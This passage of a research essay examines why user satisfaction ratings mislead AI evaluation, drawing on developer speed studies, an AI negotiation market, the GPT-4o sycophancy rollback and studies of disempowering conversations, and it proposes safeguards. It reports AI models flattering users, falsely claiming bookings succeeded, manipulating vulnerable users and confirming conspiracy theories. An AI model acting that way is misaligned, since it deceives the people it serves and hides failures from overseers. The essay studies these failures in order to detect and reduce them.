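The trial compared developers' beliefs about their speed with their measured speed, which isn't the same as measuring satisfaction. A developer who takes longer but finds the work less tiring may still be well served. One participant hesitated to join METR's next experiment because "I really like using AI". A high rating from this person could accurately reflect how the work felt but be a poor guide to how long it took.

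The 19% figure describes older tools, and it was uncertain even then. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis that allows for variation in results between trials, puts the probability of a slowdown at 66% to 79%. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which METR began in August 2025 with newer tools. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, the estimate is 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

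METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the real speed-up was probably larger. More developers were unwilling to do half their work without AI, so the experiment lost some of the people who expected to gain most. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others ran several assistants at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

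Newer evidence points to real gains. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot on making a program run faster, participants with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that participants with Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI raised coding productivity, but that software output did not rise as much. With AI agents, reviewing code took longer and more changes needed revision. A developer who feels faster may therefore be right about their own work, while a colleague spends some of the saved time checking it. The developer's satisfaction rating would not reflect the time the colleague spent.

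People's estimates of their gains also depend on what they are asked. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier mismatch, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could see published work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

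### Worse prices, similar ratings

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI models traded real belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. The models then negotiated with one another without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel, and in two of them each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, or by the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

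Opus got better deals than Haiku. People it represented completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, a substantial difference when the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

The survey afterwards showed little sign of this advantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is midway between unfair to one party and unfair to the other, people rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Satisfaction was about 0.22 points higher with Opus, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus results higher and 11 the Haiku results.

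Anthropic may be right that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage, but its study was too small to rule out a moderate difference in satisfaction. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval for that difference of about −0.3 to +0.7 points. If 70% of all people preferred the stronger model's results, a test with 28 people would detect this only about half the time. The average fairness rating could also hide a difference. If the ends of the scale stood for "unfair to the buyer" and "unfair to the seller", the ratings of deals that were bad for Haiku's buyers and of deals that were bad for its sellers would cancel out.

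Some participants may also have noticed the prices and not cared much. They saw the results of all four markets before ranking them, and somebody clearing out a garage may be happy to sell the bike for $38. Their satisfaction would be genuine, but it wouldn't help anyone choose an assistant that negotiates well. To judge negotiation, an evaluator has to compare prices for the same item.

### Systems that learn to please

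A rating becomes less informative once developers train an assistant to raise it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, excessively flattering and agreeable, a fault known as *sycophancy*. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check, and acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Before the release, A/B tests suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update. Because several things changed at once,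 the episode doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Some models learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when it hadn't. In another test, where only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving well with the rest. An average rating would not reveal this, and a tester who read a few dozen conversations could easily miss it.

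Developers often train assistants using a *preference model* that predicts which answers people will prefer, rather than training directly on users' ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a model encourages answers that take over the user's judgement, for example by settling a moral question instead of asking what the user values. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out such answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each 32 times. They then used a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best answer from samples of different sizes.

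A preference model that favoured these answers would choose them more often as the sample grew. Their share stayed roughly the same, so the model neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged them. This is better than the GPT-4o episode might suggest, but such a model would not correct an assistant that already answers this way. The prompts were artificial, and the language model that classified the answers sometimes gave different labels to answers with no apparent difference.

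### Conversations that users like and may regret

Sharma and colleagues also looked for the potential for disempowerment in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. They call a conversation disempowering if it leads someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. The potential for false beliefs was the most common of the three, and it was severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

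Among more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

When there were signs that harm had occurred, and not just the potential for it, ratings differed by the type of harm. People who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Some of them had acted on conspiracy theories that the AI had confirmed, for instance by ending a relationship, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret. People who had sent messages written by the AI and felt that the words weren't their own gave ratings well below average. The method partly explains this difference, because the cases involving messages were often identified by expressions of regret.

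These results suggest that users often don't mark disempowering conversations down, but they don't show that people liked the conversations *because* they were disempowering. Someone who asks for a break-up message may be rating how well it is written. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply.

The evidence about later harm is even thinner. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they could detect regret only if the user expressed it in that same conversation. A person who sent the message, lost a friend and never mentioned it to Claude would count as a satisfied user.

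### Is it paternalistic to overrule a rating?

If people like these conversations, an evaluator who calls them harmful may seem to be telling adults how to live. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer, and that deference isn't harmful in itself. They also argue that an AI that replaces the user's values with its own risks disempowering the user, even when the aim is to help.

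The objection is convincing when the user knows the relevant facts and would give the same rating later. Suppose Ben lets an assistant write all his messages, knows how they come across, and is still happy with the arrangement a year later. An evaluator may think this is a bad way to keep friends, but has no grounds for recording Ben as dissatisfied.

The objection that correcting a rating overrules the user is much less convincing when the user is missing a fact. Telling Ana that her payment failed doesn't overrule her, because her rating assumed that she had a ticket. The same applies to telling a developer how long the tasks took or a seller what price the other model got for the bike. All three can still keep their original ratings.

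Regret is harder to interpret because the same person makes both judgements, and the later one isn't always better. Ana might regret paying for a refundable ticket only because her plans didn't change, even though it was a sensible choice at the time. In a follow-up, evaluators should ask her how she feels about the result and whether she would want the assistant to make the same choice again with the same information.

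The hardest case is a user who holds a false belief and rejects the correction. The evaluator can record the assistant's false statement as an error and report the user's satisfaction beside it, which overrules no one. Changing the assistant so that it stops confirming the belief does go against what the user wants, but an assistant has no duty to say false things because someone enjoys hearing them. When other people bear the harm, as when an owner wants a self-driving car to speed, the user's approval isn't enough to justify the behavior.

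### Five safeguards

These cases suggest five safeguards, none of which would have caught every problem.

| Safeguard | False reports of success | Misjudged speed or price | Training to please | Conversations users may regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate again after seeing the facts | Reduced the share judged done from 55% to 33% | Would reveal slower work if users saw a fair comparison | Could expose bad advice, but not flattery the user enjoys | Would help only users who accept the correction |
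| Pair ratings with task success and a check of the assistant's report | Catches the failure and the false message | Catches slower work and worse prices | Catches sycophancy if a test measures it | Catches false claims, but not choices that don't fit the user's values |
| Ask again later | Catches missing tickets when people need them | Adds little without a comparison | May catch advice that turns out badly | Catches regret over messages, but not lasting false beliefs |
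| Keep training ratings apart from evaluation ratings | No direct effect | No direct effect | Shows whether the gains extend to new raters, but not whether they also like flattery | Same limit if new raters like the conversations too |
| Limit personal data | No direct effect | No direct effect | Gives the system less information for targeting people | Protects users who disclosed a crisis |

When users rate again, the evaluator should show them the outcome alongside their original request. Otherwise an assistant that stopped because the user asked it to may seem to have failed, as happened with the second ratings in *PersonaCUABench*. If the rating concerns saved time, telling a developer that a task took three hours is of little use unless they also know how long similar tasks take without AI.

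Checking the assistant's report means comparing each claim in its final message with the records. In Ana's case, a program could check whether the airline has the booking, whether the price matches the amount charged, and whether the assistant asked before paying. If the task failed and the report was false but the user still gave a high rating, the case should go straight to a human reviewer.

A follow-up should come after the consequences have appeared, which for a flight means after the trip and for a difficult message means after the other person has replied. It also needs to include people who have stopped using the assistant, since they may have the most to regret.

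Separate evaluation ratings are necessary, but the GPT-4o episode shows that they aren't enough. OpenAI's A/B tests collected new reactions from users, and those were positive too. If people generally enjoy flattery, new raters will reward it as the old ones did. An evaluator also needs a measure that flattery can't improve. For example, a tester could confidently make false claims and count how often the assistant agrees. Developers should also keep that test out of training, or the assistant may learn to pass it without becoming more honest elsewhere.

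The other safeguards create a privacy problem, because following up with people and checking what happened to them requires information about their lives. Sharma and colleagues used a tool that summarises groups of conversations without showing researchers the raw text. Their privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations, so they couldn't tell whether users had regrets later. Researchers could learn this from a smaller panel of volunteers who agree to follow-ups, without tracking everyone.

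An evaluator can keep far less than the full conversation, even for volunteers. For Ana, the evaluator needs to record the type of task, her ratings and their dates, whether the booking existed, and whether the assistant reported it truthfully and asked before paying. The evaluator doesn't need her passport number, card details or reason for travelling. Once she has answered the last follow-up, the evaluator can delete the contact details that link the record to her.
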